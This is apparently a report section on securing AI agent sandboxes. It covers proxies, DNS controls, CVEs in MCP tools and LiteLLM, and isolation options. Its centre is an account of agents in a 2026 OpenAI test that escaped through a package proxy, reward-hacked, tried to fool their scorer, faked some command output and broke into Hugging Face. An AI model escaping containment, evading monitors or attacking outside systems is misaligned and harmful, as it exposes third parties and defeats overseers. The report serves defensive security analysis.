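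An attacker who has copied a signing key or created a long-lived token keeps access even after the operator installs the patch. Hogue-Spears advises revoking and reissuing every administrator token on any self-hosted server that ran a version vulnerable to CVE-2026-82329. The operator should also look for unknown accounts and plugins, replace the signing keys, and rebuild the cache from a clean source. On July 19, agents in a later OpenAI test recovered key material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to make themselves administrators again.

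## Domain filters, tool proxies and model gateways

A sandboxed agent can usually contact servers other than a package proxy. Coding agents send web traffic through a filtering proxy. They may also use tool proxies, which connect them to outside tools, and model gateways, which forward their requests to language model providers. Most of the documented flaws in these servers are simpler than Artifactory's, and several were caused by a bad default or a missing permission check.

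### How a domain allowlist works

A list of permitted domains is effective only if sandboxed code cannot bypass the proxy that enforces it. Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable, but a hostile program can ignore the variable and connect directly, so the operating system has to block direct connections. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a local socket (a channel between programs on one machine). According to Anthropic, the socket connects to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and enforces the list.

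Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user. Administrators can make it block unlisted domains without asking, which is better for runs where nobody is there to answer.

Docker's sandboxes similarly send all outgoing TCP traffic, which includes most web traffic, through a proxy on the host and block other protocols by default, according to Docker's *Local policy*. The user starts from one of three presets. "Open" allows every destination, "Balanced" allows a standard list that includes package managers, code hosts and cloud services, and "Locked Down" allows nothing until someone adds a rule.

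The preset's name doesn't fully determine what a sandbox can contact. Docker's kits, bundles of settings for particular agents, can add permitted destinations even under the "Locked Down" preset. Docker also reuses a preset from an earlier installation without asking. A reviewer should therefore list the rules in force.

### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. To open an HTTPS connection through a proxy, a program first sends the proxy the host's name. The proxy then relays encrypted bytes. It can measure how much data passes, but it can't read the page's full address or the content. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way.

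Such a proxy can only allow or block a whole host. Docker warns that allowing github.com gives an agent access to anything users have published there, and that the agent could use the site to send data out. OpenAI's agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face in much the same way.

A program can also get past a domain filter through domain fronting, in which it gives the proxy a permitted name and puts a different one inside the encrypted request. This can work because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines and may use the encrypted name to choose the site. Docker describes this weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

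An operator can address both problems with TLS inspection, in which the proxy decrypts the traffic. The proxy presents its own certificate for each site, and the sandbox accepts it because the operator has installed the proxy's certificate authority there. The proxy then opens a separate encrypted connection to the real site. Because the proxy can read the decrypted traffic, it can apply rules to individual pages and compare the two host names.

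*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that blocks the request types used for uploading. The proxy can enforce this restriction on HTTPS traffic only if it decrypts and inspects the traffic, because encryption hides the request type. Even then, a program can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it asks to read.

Inspection breaks programs that accept only a site's own certificate, and it exposes every password to the proxy in readable form. Anyone who steals the proxy's signing key could impersonate any website to the sandbox. If an agent needs only a few sites where strangers can't publish, a list of exact host names probably gives most of the benefit without these risks. Inspection is easier to justify when an agent handles confidential data and needs a site such as GitHub, where strangers can publish.

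### Why name resolution needs its own control

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a website's name into the numerical address a program needs to connect to it. A program can also use DNS to send data without connecting to any website, because a lookup normally ends up at a server chosen by the domain's owner, and both the name being looked up and the reply can contain data. A program in a sandbox with no web access but a working DNS resolver can therefore exchange data, slowly, with anyone who owns a domain. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past a DNS filter and contacted an outside service on September 20, 2026.

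The simplest control is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. A program that uses a proxy can send it the host name, and the proxy should check the name against its list before looking it up. Most lookups use UDP, which Docker blocks by default, but operators should also ensure that no resolver on the host forwards lookups for the sandbox. Reviewers can test this by looking up a name from inside the sandbox, in a domain whose DNS server they control, and confirming that no query reaches that server.

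The proxy has to check addresses as well as names, because the owner of a permitted domain can point it to an internal database or the cloud metadata service at any time. The proxy should look up the name once, reject internal addresses, and connect to the same address it checked, because a second lookup may return a different one.

### An empty list that left the network open

Anthropic publishes Claude Code's sandboxing code as a separate package, sandbox-runtime. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the package did not properly enforce network restrictions when the policy listed no permitted domains. A user who listed no domains in order to block all network access could therefore have given the agent access to the internet.

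The advisory attributes the flaw to "a bug in sandboxing logic" without further detail. The failure occurred only with an empty list, so a test that permits one site and tries another could easily have missed it.

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the flaw's severity as 1.8 out of 10. That seems far too low for anyone who relied on the sandbox to keep an agent offline.

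### Tool proxies for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a calendar search, and the agent product connects to it as a client. The client can contact a remote server over the web, or start a local server itself and exchange text with it through the server's standard input and output (stdio).

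The settings for a stdio server include the command that starts it. Anyone who can submit those settings to a client or proxy can therefore run a command on the machine where that software runs.

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, consists of an interface and a proxy that starts the servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) explains that the proxy did not authenticate requests, so anyone who could contact it could run commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates the flaw Critical, at 9.4.

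Developers often leave authentication out of such tools because the tools run on their own computers. But other programs on the same computer can usually connect to these tools, and sometimes a web page open in the browser can too. If an agent's sandbox shares the computer's network, the agent can use an unauthenticated tool to run commands outside the sandbox.

Peles's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* describes mcp-remote as a proxy for MCP clients. When an MCP server requires users to sign in, it sends the client the address of an authorization page. The victim only had to connect to a malicious server, which, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), could craft that address so that mcp-remote ran an operating-system command.

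A proxy should treat any address a server sends as data, accept only ordinary web addresses, and never insert one into a command. Because a tool proxy often exchanges data with servers run by strangers, it should also run in its own sandbox, with only the credentials its tools need.

The danger in stdio settings appeared again in 2026, in the model gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM let users preview an MCP server before saving its settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) records that the preview accepted a full stdio configuration and ran its command on the gateway's machine. Any valid gateway key was enough to use the preview, including the low-privilege kind that an operator might give a sandboxed agent.

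On June 8, 2026, CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) notes that no details of the attacks were available. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation were still receiving attempts on November 7, although the 30-day average of attempts was less than half the 90-day average.

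Operators may have had this flaw without knowingly installing LiteLLM. MITRE's record includes Red Hat's finding that three versions of its OpenShift AI product contained affected components.

### Model gateways and the LiteLLM compromise

A model gateway accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many model providers. It stores the providers' keys and gives each user a separate key. This keeps the providers' keys out of the sandbox, as does the credential-injecting proxy that Tailscale suggests for workers. However, an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all of the providers' keys.

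On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python Package Index. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It sent what it found to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. (An allowlist with a broad pattern for anything containing "litellm" would have let this traffic through, which is a reason to list exact host names.)

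*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the attack began when LiteLLM's build system, which did not pin the version of the vulnerability scanner Trivy, ran a compromised copy of it. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the compromised scanner could read those credentials.

The attackers uploaded their releases directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged. A user who reviewed the public code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

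Accounts differ on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads and estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a malicious release, so PyPI's longer figure looks more likely. LiteLLM tells users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, which is the safest window to use.

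PyPI concludes that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and so took the newest one. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because its dependencies were pinned. Some victims had LiteLLM only because an agent framework or MCP server had installed it as a dependency.

Dholakia and Jaff reported soon afterwards that they had investigated and found no way to attack the LiteLLM proxy without authenticating. In April, an advisory described an attack that needed no authentication and used a flaw already present in releases from before the compromise.

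OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) describes CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM model gateway. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it inserted the key into the text of a database query, so untrusted text could become part of the command. An attacker without a valid key could read the gateway's database, possibly change it, and gain access to the credentials the gateway managed. The fix passes the key to the database as data, separately from the query.

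Attackers were using the flaw within days of its disclosure, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, which cites the security company Sysdig. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer recommend that operators review the database's query history if an untrusted network could reach an affected gateway. A sandbox that runs untrusted code counts as such a network, so the advice applies to most agent platforms that used an affected version.

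### Fixes for the recurring causes

| Flaw | Affected versions | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66479, sandbox-runtime | Before 0.0.16 | An empty allowlist left the network open | 0.0.16 |
| CVE-2025-49596, MCP Inspector | Before 0.14.1 | A local service did not authenticate callers | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2025-6514, mcp-remote | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | The proxy trusted an address from a server | 0.1.16 |
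| CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | Any key holder could run commands | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | Untrusted text became part of a database query | 1.83.7 |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | An unpinned build tool could read publishing credentials | Removed from PyPI; use 1.83.7 or later |

A network control **fails closed** if traffic stops whenever the control is missing, broken or wrongly configured. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't fail closed by default. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. This may be acceptable when someone is watching the screen, but nobody reads the warning in an unattended run. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true prevents Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

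Claude Code may also ask permission to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can prevent this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. But they can't stop developers from adding entries to `excludedCommands`, a list of programs that always run outside the sandbox, so a reviewer should inspect that list on each machine.

To test the whole arrangement, the reviewer can check that attempts to contact an outside site fail when the allowlist is empty, when the proxy is stopped, and when a required sandbox package is removed.

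Any local service that can start programs or use credentials should require a secret from its callers, such as a random token created at startup, and reject requests from unrelated web pages. Authentication alone would not have prevented CVE-2026-42271, because the attacker already had a valid key. LiteLLM's fix restricts the preview feature to administrators. For operators who can't upgrade, Help Net Security relays advice to block the preview feature, limit network access to the gateway and replace the credentials it stores.

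**Keys should stay outside the sandbox.** By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that commonly store AWS credentials and SSH keys, so users have to block those locations with the `denyRead` setting. On a shared platform, the model providers' keys should stay in a gateway on a separate machine, and each sandbox should get a gateway key that expires when its run ends.

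Operators can limit the damage from a compromised gateway by running separate gateways for production and experiments, each with its own provider keys. This takes more work to maintain, but it leaves fewer keys to replace after a breach. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) advises anyone who ran the malicious LiteLLM releases to assume that every credential available to them was exposed.

PyPI recommends using lock files with checksums to pin and verify releases. Pinning only the version number is weaker, because an attacker with a stolen publishing credential might add a malicious file to an existing release. PyPI now limits this attack by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, a change its blog announced in July (quoted in Willison, 2026).

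PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases less than, for example, three days old. This would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI quarantined them within hours. A cooldown works only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

Publishers can make stolen credentials less useful with PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. LiteLLM has adopted the feature and now also signs its Docker images, so an operator can check that an image came from the company before running it.

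Operators still need to review pinned versions regularly. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release that it had verified. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware, but it contained CVE-2026-42208 and CVE-2026-42271. An operator who pinned it and stopped checking advisories would have been running a gateway with two flaws that attackers were exploiting by June.

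## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used the company's package proxy to reach the internet, ran code in a container that a third party had left open on a cloud service, and then broke into the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

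### What ExploitGym asked the agents to do

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent one software vulnerability. To pass, the agent must exploit it on a running copy of the software and retrieve a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag in any other way.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the prompt and harness of its coding agent Codex could cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. This is encouraging for Codex users, but the experiments measured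 the models' inclination rather than their ability, and someone who wanted to attack with a similar model would leave the prompt out.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit with the intended vulnerability. Even 30% would be 269 tasks, which is more than 198, so either the estimate is too high or some of the correct answers OpenAI recorded came from cheating. Cheating is plausible because, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

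The 198 unsolved tasks had a large effect on the agents' behavior and made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they were allowed to work, and some were allowed to work for days.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

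### The boundaries that failed

The first known attempt to escape through the proxy happened on May 8, during a training run. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried unsuccessfully to use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make the package proxy fetch outside material.

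The table lists the main events that followed. The last column is analysis that does not come from any of the companies. It gives a control that would have closed each route, although the agents might have found another.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened | Control that would have broken the link (analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent's SSRF attempt fails, but the agent writes a file to the proxy | A package server that stores nothing at a sandbox's request |
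| May 26 | Agents reach the internet by SSRF through the proxy | A frozen package snapshot on a server with no route to the internet |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the proxy | A plain file server, which has no administrator tokens to steal |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI takes the proxy offline and rebuilds it | A rebuild without the internet connection |
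| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy | A separate firewall that lets the proxy contact only listed registries |
| July 9 | Agents run code in a stranger's container on the cloud service Modal | Authentication on the container's public address |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset | Automatic scanning for published tokens, followed by revocation |
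| July 11 | A malicious dataset discloses a worker's credentials at 04:38; an agent runs the first command on a worker at 16:07 | A loader that refuses outside references and templates in uploads |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | None (disclosure) |
| July 19 | Agents in a later test take over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure; a monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate | Signing keys stored where sandboxes can't reach them, and replaced after a compromise |
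| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | None (disclosure) |

The rebuild of July 6 partly worked. OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and their attempts to regain that access failed until July 13, when they exploited the flaw in Ruby package handling ("Package proxies as a way out of the sandbox"). Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server also failed.

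But the server still had an internet connection, and agents were using it again by 00:06 on July 8. According to Wijk and colleagues, the first agents in their data had started at about 21:00 on July 7. If the agents that got out were from the same batch of runs, they took roughly three hours to do so.

The events of July 9 show why a package proxy is part of the security boundary. An agent escaped its container and gained root access to the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. When it tried to connect directly to the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked it. The agent then bypassed those controls by sending its traffic through the package proxy, which was allowed to connect.

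Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared findings through the package service, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The section "What a compromised loading worker can reach" describes how much access they gained there.

The attack slowed at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't been discussing a time when their budgets would run out. Others continued for another day and a half and copied Hugging Face's source code, among other things, before Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The attack's short duration is therefore weak evidence that anyone's defences contained it.

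When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list while responding to the attack. Both companies realized from the match that they might be investigating the same incident. The section "Testing, patching, detection and shutdown" covers earlier warnings that OpenAI received.

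### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and went looking for them in order to cheat. In training or testing, this is called reward hacking, which means that a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, concluded that the agents had worked out within about four hours how to produce a valid flag for any task without attacking anything. The agents did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent the following days trying to fool or tamper with that scorer. Most of those that gave a reason for joining the attack on Hugging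 Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Some were looking for answers to particular tasks or for useful credentials.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents feared, so they could probably have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. One of the leading agents also hoped that Hugging Face's servers were running the ExploitGym targets and assigned other agents to look for a connection, but they found none.

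Hugging Face held benchmark solutions, but the agents were interested in it largely because of guesses about a scoring system, and some of those guesses were wrong. A company therefore can't rule itself out as a target just by removing answer keys from its servers.

The evidence about the agents' motives is good but has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and many agents stated their aims outright. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors they were slow to notice and may have made others they missed. They also found that agents had faked the output of some commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small and obvious test.

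OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The broad account of the agents' aims is still probably right, since it draws on both their reasoning and their messages to one another, but the exact proportions are less reliable.

Training had made this behavior more likely. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a way into the environment where the copy was stored, pasted the copy into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when agents could get internet access through the package proxy, so the model may have learned that attacking the proxy was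 worth trying.

The test's scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune, cites an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat couldn't lower its grade. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one simulated cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

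OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

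No court has tested Bonta's claims yet, but OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to call what happened in July "unexpected". By the end of May, agents had attacked the proxy because of an impossible task, communicated through it, reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face tokens. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. That would explain why they missed the danger, but others at the company had seen parts of it.

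### What zero-days did and what open access did

The agents used zero-days to get out of OpenAI's network. JFrog confirmed that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in self-hosted Artifactory, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog counted nine. The ExploitGym runs had no direct internet access, so the agents could not have used leaked passwords or open servers elsewhere without a flaw in the proxy.

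Outside OpenAI, the agents relied much more on access that others had left available. The 14 Hugging Face tokens belonged to real users and were in a public dataset. Normally anyone can upload a dataset after opening an account, but Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. The tokens let them act through established accounts. A password from a public archive of pasted text gave them access to an account at a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they kept files and stolen credentials from July 9 to 13.

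The container on Modal was an unauthenticated service. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had published an address through which anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's sandboxes. Modal's own platform and isolation were not compromised. The container ran a test program labelled CyberGym, the name of a benchmark much like ExploitGym, which led to some confusion about who was responsible. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face clarified on July 30 that an unknown third party had set up the program, and that the exposed address was not part of the standard CyberGym software.

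The agents already had internet access when they took over this container. They used the container because it was more convenient. It could run scripts and send ordinary web requests, while the proxy allowed only limited requests. Authentication on the container would have slowed the agents but might not have stopped them.

Shared and anonymous access also helped the agents inside OpenAI. On June 26, agents used a package credential shared by many workloads to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed that credential when it rebuilt the server, but on July 9 the new server issued agents year-long access tokens for an anonymous user. OpenAI doesn't say whether a setting or another flaw allowed this. Either way, removing the credential from the sandboxes gave less protection than it appeared to, because the server still accepted callers without credentials.

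"Zero-day" fits what happened at Hugging Face less well. The company did not know about the flaws in its loader, but the one that exposed the first credentials came from a documented feature of a file format ("Data formats and configurations that misdirect a loader"). The agents then advanced largely with credentials they found on the workers.

The open access through exposed tokens, shared accounts and open addresses would have been easier to prevent than the zero-days. Anyone who looks for such openings can see them, and their owners could have removed them before July.

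### Incidents that needed no broken boundary

Some OpenAI agents had already got into Hugging Face accounts without exploiting a flaw in the proxy. Agents in an unrelated training run were allowed to read web pages through WebCache, OpenAI's controlled browsing service. On May 26, they found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository and built a small web proxy on Hugging Face's application-hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

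The environment was at fault there because it let a browsing service meant for research send requests that changed other people's accounts. A stricter rule would have prevented this. ChatGPT's code sandbox had a similar flaw earlier in the year. It blocked ordinary web traffic but still answered DNS queries, which researchers at the security company Check Point used to create a hidden two-way channel, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

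A reviewer can find openings like these by comparing what a sandbox can do with what its operator intended. The same review would have helped less in July, because the ExploitGym environment had no direct internet access, as its designers intended, and the agents got out by exploiting software that the designers had trusted. Even a correctly configured test can fail if it depends on a vulnerable proxy.

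Counts of similar incidents are large but hard to interpret. The Fortune article relayed by Financiarul cites more than 100 cases in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organizations, including websites of US government agencies. California's complaint covers only OpenAI. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases.

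Neither count is defined clearly enough to compare the two or to separate misconfigured tests from exploited flaws. CBS News also reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be true of misaligned behavior in general, and Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised communication between other companies' agents. But it doesn't show that other labs had an incident this severe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

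### How much of the attack was new

OpenAI calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". It argues that companies can no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by what a human team can coordinate. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings and analysis, wrote after the first disclosures that the techniques were mundane and only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. It also warned that a story about a dangerously powerful model serves as advertising, and that readers should treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone independent corroborated it.

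The two positions are closer than they sound and differ mainly on how much defenders have to change. OpenAI concedes in its report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends familiar measures such as least privilege and strong authentication.

The record supports SANS on the question of technique. SSRF, unsafe deserialization, template injection and stolen credentials were all well known before 2026, and ordinary controls could have blocked most of the routes in the table. OpenAI's statement that its agents defeated "hardened production environments" overstates how well both companies had secured their systems. Hugging Face's workers had access to credentials they did not need, and OpenAI had put hacking agents on a shared proxy with an internet connection.

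SANS was less accurate about ability. It said that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym, as evidence that models were still limited. OpenAI's later figures imply that its models had answered 700 of the 898 tasks correctly at least once. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI counts any success over many attempts, and some of those successes may have come from cheating. But an attacker can also make many attempts. "Mundane" is also a poor description of agents that had found several unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product.

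It was reasonable in July to suspect that the story was marketing, because OpenAI had published very little. Since then, the victim has reconstructed the attack from its own records, the maker of the proxy has confirmed the flaws, and outside researchers have read the agents' reasoning. The central claim, that agents carried out the intrusion without human direction, therefore no longer depends only on OpenAI's account. Some details still do, because Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's technical report.

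Only the August reports described the agents' coordination, so SANS could not have known about it. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

Coordination probably mattered less for getting into Hugging Face than for spreading through it. One agent started the search, a second found the working tokens on July 10 and built the first malicious dataset the next morning, and a third got the first command to run on a worker. Once these methods were available to all the agents, hundreds used them in parallel, and Hugging Face had to respond to all of these agents over a weekend.

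Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The events at OpenAI support this claim for controls that block one known route at a time, because agents got around those within days. They provide much less evidence about a sandbox whose package server has no internet connection, because OpenAI had not tried that before the attack.

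## Isolation that holds when a proxy or loader fails

After OpenAI's experience with its package proxy, it is safest to expect that a platform will eventually fail if its security depends on its proxy having no unknown flaws. Designers can instead assume that an attacker already controls any one component, and make sure that something else still separates that component from the internet. OpenAI adopted this assumption after the incident, and its new design accounts for the compromise of any single workload, service or machine.

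### Isolating the agent's code

Code in a container makes its system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) directly to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let the code escape. Operators can reduce the danger by blocking some system calls, but this breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), Amazon's paper on its microVM software, cites a finding that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An agent that can install any software is closer to the Ubuntu installation. Containers are attractive for their speed, which the benchmarks in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) put close to that of running without any isolation.

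gVisor handles the container's system calls in its substitute kernel. An attacker has to break gVisor first, then attack the real kernel through the smaller set of calls that gVisor itself makes. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculation runs at full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. System calls, file operations and network traffic are slower. (Most of the guide's charts use gVisor's slowest mode, so they overstate the usual cost.)

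*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. Those agents waited 500–3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model, so the extra delay hardly mattered. Agents that compile software may have more trouble. *Sandlock* (2026) warns that gVisor is slower and less compatible with some build tools because they depend on fine details of system calls. The paper promotes an alternative to gVisor, but the warning is plausible.

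A microVM gives the agent its own kernel and is designed to contain an attacker who controls that kernel. To escape, the attacker has to find a flaw in the host's virtualization support or in the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the virtual disk and network card. Firecracker, one such monitor, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in the general-purpose monitor QEMU, so an attacker has much less code to search for flaws.

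Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB of extra memory per microVM and a boot time under 125 milliseconds. The overhead was greater for disk and network access. Small random reads reached 52 MB a second on a disk capable of 1 GB a second, and network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second instead of 44. These figures are from 2020, and the team expected to improve them. Slow networking matters little for an agent that should have almost no network access, but slow disks could be a problem for a worker that converts large datasets.

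Published start-up times vary widely. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) reports 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, nearly twenty times Amazon's figure, compared with 0.57 seconds for Docker and 0.68 for gVisor. The paper presents a rival product, but test conditions may well explain most of the gap. Amazon booted a stripped-down kernel with an almost empty file system, and found that Ubuntu's standard kernel alone added 0.9 seconds. Operators should time their own images. Even 2.4 seconds is trivial for a task that lasts hours, but not for a service that starts a new sandbox for every few lines of code.

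Hardware support can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Amazon left support for graphics processors (GPUs) out of Firecracker, and machine-learning agents often need GPUs. The design in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine by default. It uses a container, which it treats as the weaker boundary, only for GPU work, where giving a virtual machine access to the GPU would be too awkward. Usability also varies. *SideKernel* compares five sandboxes for coding agents. Two of them, including the paper's own tool, passed 19 of 23 usability tests, and the other three passed 12.

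There is also some dispute about whether virtual machines improve security as much as their makers claim. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* found that Kata Containers, which run each container in a virtual machine, did no better than ordinary containers on a measure based on how much of the host kernel's code a platform uses. But the amount of code alone is a crude guide to risk. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which in their experience is mostly the code that virtual machine monitors use. They work for Firecracker's maker, so they are not neutral, but the evidence is still useful.

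### How often models escape containers

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) set 18 tasks that required a model to escape a container and read a file on its host. They planted a known weakness in each task and ran every container inside a virtual machine so that an escape did no harm. They told the models to escape but not which weakness to use.

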